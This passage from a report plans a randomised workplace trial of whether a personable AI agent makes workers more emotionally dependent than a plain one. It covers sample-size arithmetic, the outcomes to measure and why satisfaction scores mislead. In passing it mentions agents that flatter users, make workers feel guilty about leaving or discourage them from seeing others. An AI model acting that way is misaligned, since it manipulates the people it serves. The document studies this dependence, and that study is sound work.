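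Totals for large groups are more useful than individual results and reveal less about each person. A company could count the detector's flags before and after it changes the agent's instructions, then delete the individual results. It could also run the detector on its own computers, as the researchers did, so that no conversations go to another supplier.

Flag totals are more useful for comparisons over time than for estimating the number of real cases. If the detector raises 12,890 flags and its false-alarm rate is 1%, an analyst can calculate that there are 1,000 real cases. But if the true rate is 1.1%, the detector will raise 14,089 flags, and an analyst who still assumes 1% will estimate about 2,350 cases instead of 1,000. Comparing totals over time avoids much of this problem, provided the detector stays the same and the agent's new wording doesn't change how often the detector errs.

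### A trial of two agents

Monitoring can show that workers confide in the agent more after an update, but the cause may be a round of redundancies in the same month. To find out whether the agent's manner affects how much they confide, the company needs to randomly assign workers to versions with different manners. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with workers.

One version could be plain, like the invoice agent that greeted Dana, and the other personable, like Mia. Both should use the same model, tools and memory, and differ only in their standing instructions. The company should check beforehand that the two are equally accurate, because instructions to be warm can increase errors. The personable version should be no warmer than products already on sale, and should never make workers feel guilty about leaving or discourage them from seeing other people.

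The company should assign each version of the agent to whole teams rather than individuals. If one teammate's agent were plain and another's flattering, the two would soon discover the difference. The trial should also run for more than a month, since in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness at parting from the AI grew mostly in the last week.

Suppose that 40% of workers with the plain agent turn to a colleague first when something at work upsets them, and the company wants to know whether the personable agent lowers this to 35%. By the usual standards, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of workers needed for each version is then roughly

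(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% one. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person, and the 0.05 at the end is the difference the company wants to detect. Because that difference is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of workers needed.

Assigning whole teams to each version further increases the number of workers needed. Teammates share a manager and habits, so their answers tend to be similar, and each additional teammate adds less information than someone from another team would. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.05 and each team has ten people, the company must multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45, for a total of about 4,260 workers, with 2,130 for each version.

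Few employers could manage that. A company with 500 workers using the agent could reliably detect only a large fall, from 40% to about 26%, so a result of "no significant difference" would not be reassuring. These figures also hold only if nobody drops out, but fewer than two in five of the people who enrolled in the 28-day trial with OpenAI could be included in the analysis.

Several employers could run the trial together. They could ask everyone the same question before it starts and adjust for the answers. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.5, this would reduce the sample needed by about a quarter, to roughly 1,600 for each version. Scores on a scale also require fewer people than yes-or-no answers. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, about 570 workers for each version would be enough, even in teams of ten.

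### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Support-seeking | Ask workers whom they turned to first the last time work upset them | Some may give the answer they think the employer wants |
| Errors caught | Plant known errors in the agent's drafts and count how many workers find | Someone must remove the rest before a draft leaves the building |
| Disclosure | Count personal conversations for each version, without names | The detector may make more mistakes with one version than the other |
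| Distress at withdrawal | Switch everyone to an equally capable agent and ask how they feel about it | A new layout can annoy people too |
| Productivity | Count finished work, after subtracting work that someone had to redo | Teams do different jobs, so compare each with its own past |

The company should name one of these as the main outcome before the trial starts. If it tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the agents don't differ, it has a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Support-seeking is the best choice, because emotional dependence involves the agent taking the place of other people.

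For the withdrawal test, workers need a replacement agent. If the company only switched the old one off, an analyst who could no longer write her own database queries would be distressed even if she felt nothing for the agent. When the replacement does the same work, any remaining distress is more likely to be about the workers' bond with the old agent. The company should announce the switch in advance and restore the old agent for anyone who is struggling.

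More disclosure isn't necessarily bad. If workers with the personable agent confide more but still talk to their colleagues and catch as many errors, the main remaining concern is who can read what they typed. The test also measures productivity because no employer will keep a plain agent that slows everybody down. The company should decide in advance how much lost output it would accept.

Outside researchers should hold the individual answers and give the employer only the results for each version. Workers should be able to refuse the surveys without their manager finding out. This matters more than usual because the whole team gets the assigned agent whether or not each member agreed.

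### Why satisfaction and time spent mislead

The satisfaction scores and usage figures that most companies already collect are poor substitutes for measuring dependence. People can be satisfied with an agent because it flatters them, as the ratings from Claude's users suggest. Scores from a short pilot are even more misleading, because an agent that seeks a relationship with its users is most appealing at first, before much attachment has formed.

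Time spent with an agent is an ambiguous sign of dependence. An hour with the procurement agent could be spent on a difficult contract or on a long complaint about Tom, and a better agent might finish the contract in ten minutes. Among the emotionally involved users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed, HAABI scores correlated more weakly with daily time spent (0.27) than with the share of interaction that was emotional (0.44). The guidelines that Sharma and colleagues used to rate Claude conversations state that 30 to 100 or more messages on a complex task are not, by themselves, a sign of dependency.

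Both figures can still help find faults. If satisfaction collapses after an update, the agent may have stopped reading invoices properly, and if nobody opens it any more, the company is wasting money on it. But the company should not use either figure to choose between the plain agent and the personable one, or to help set the bonus of whoever runs the project.
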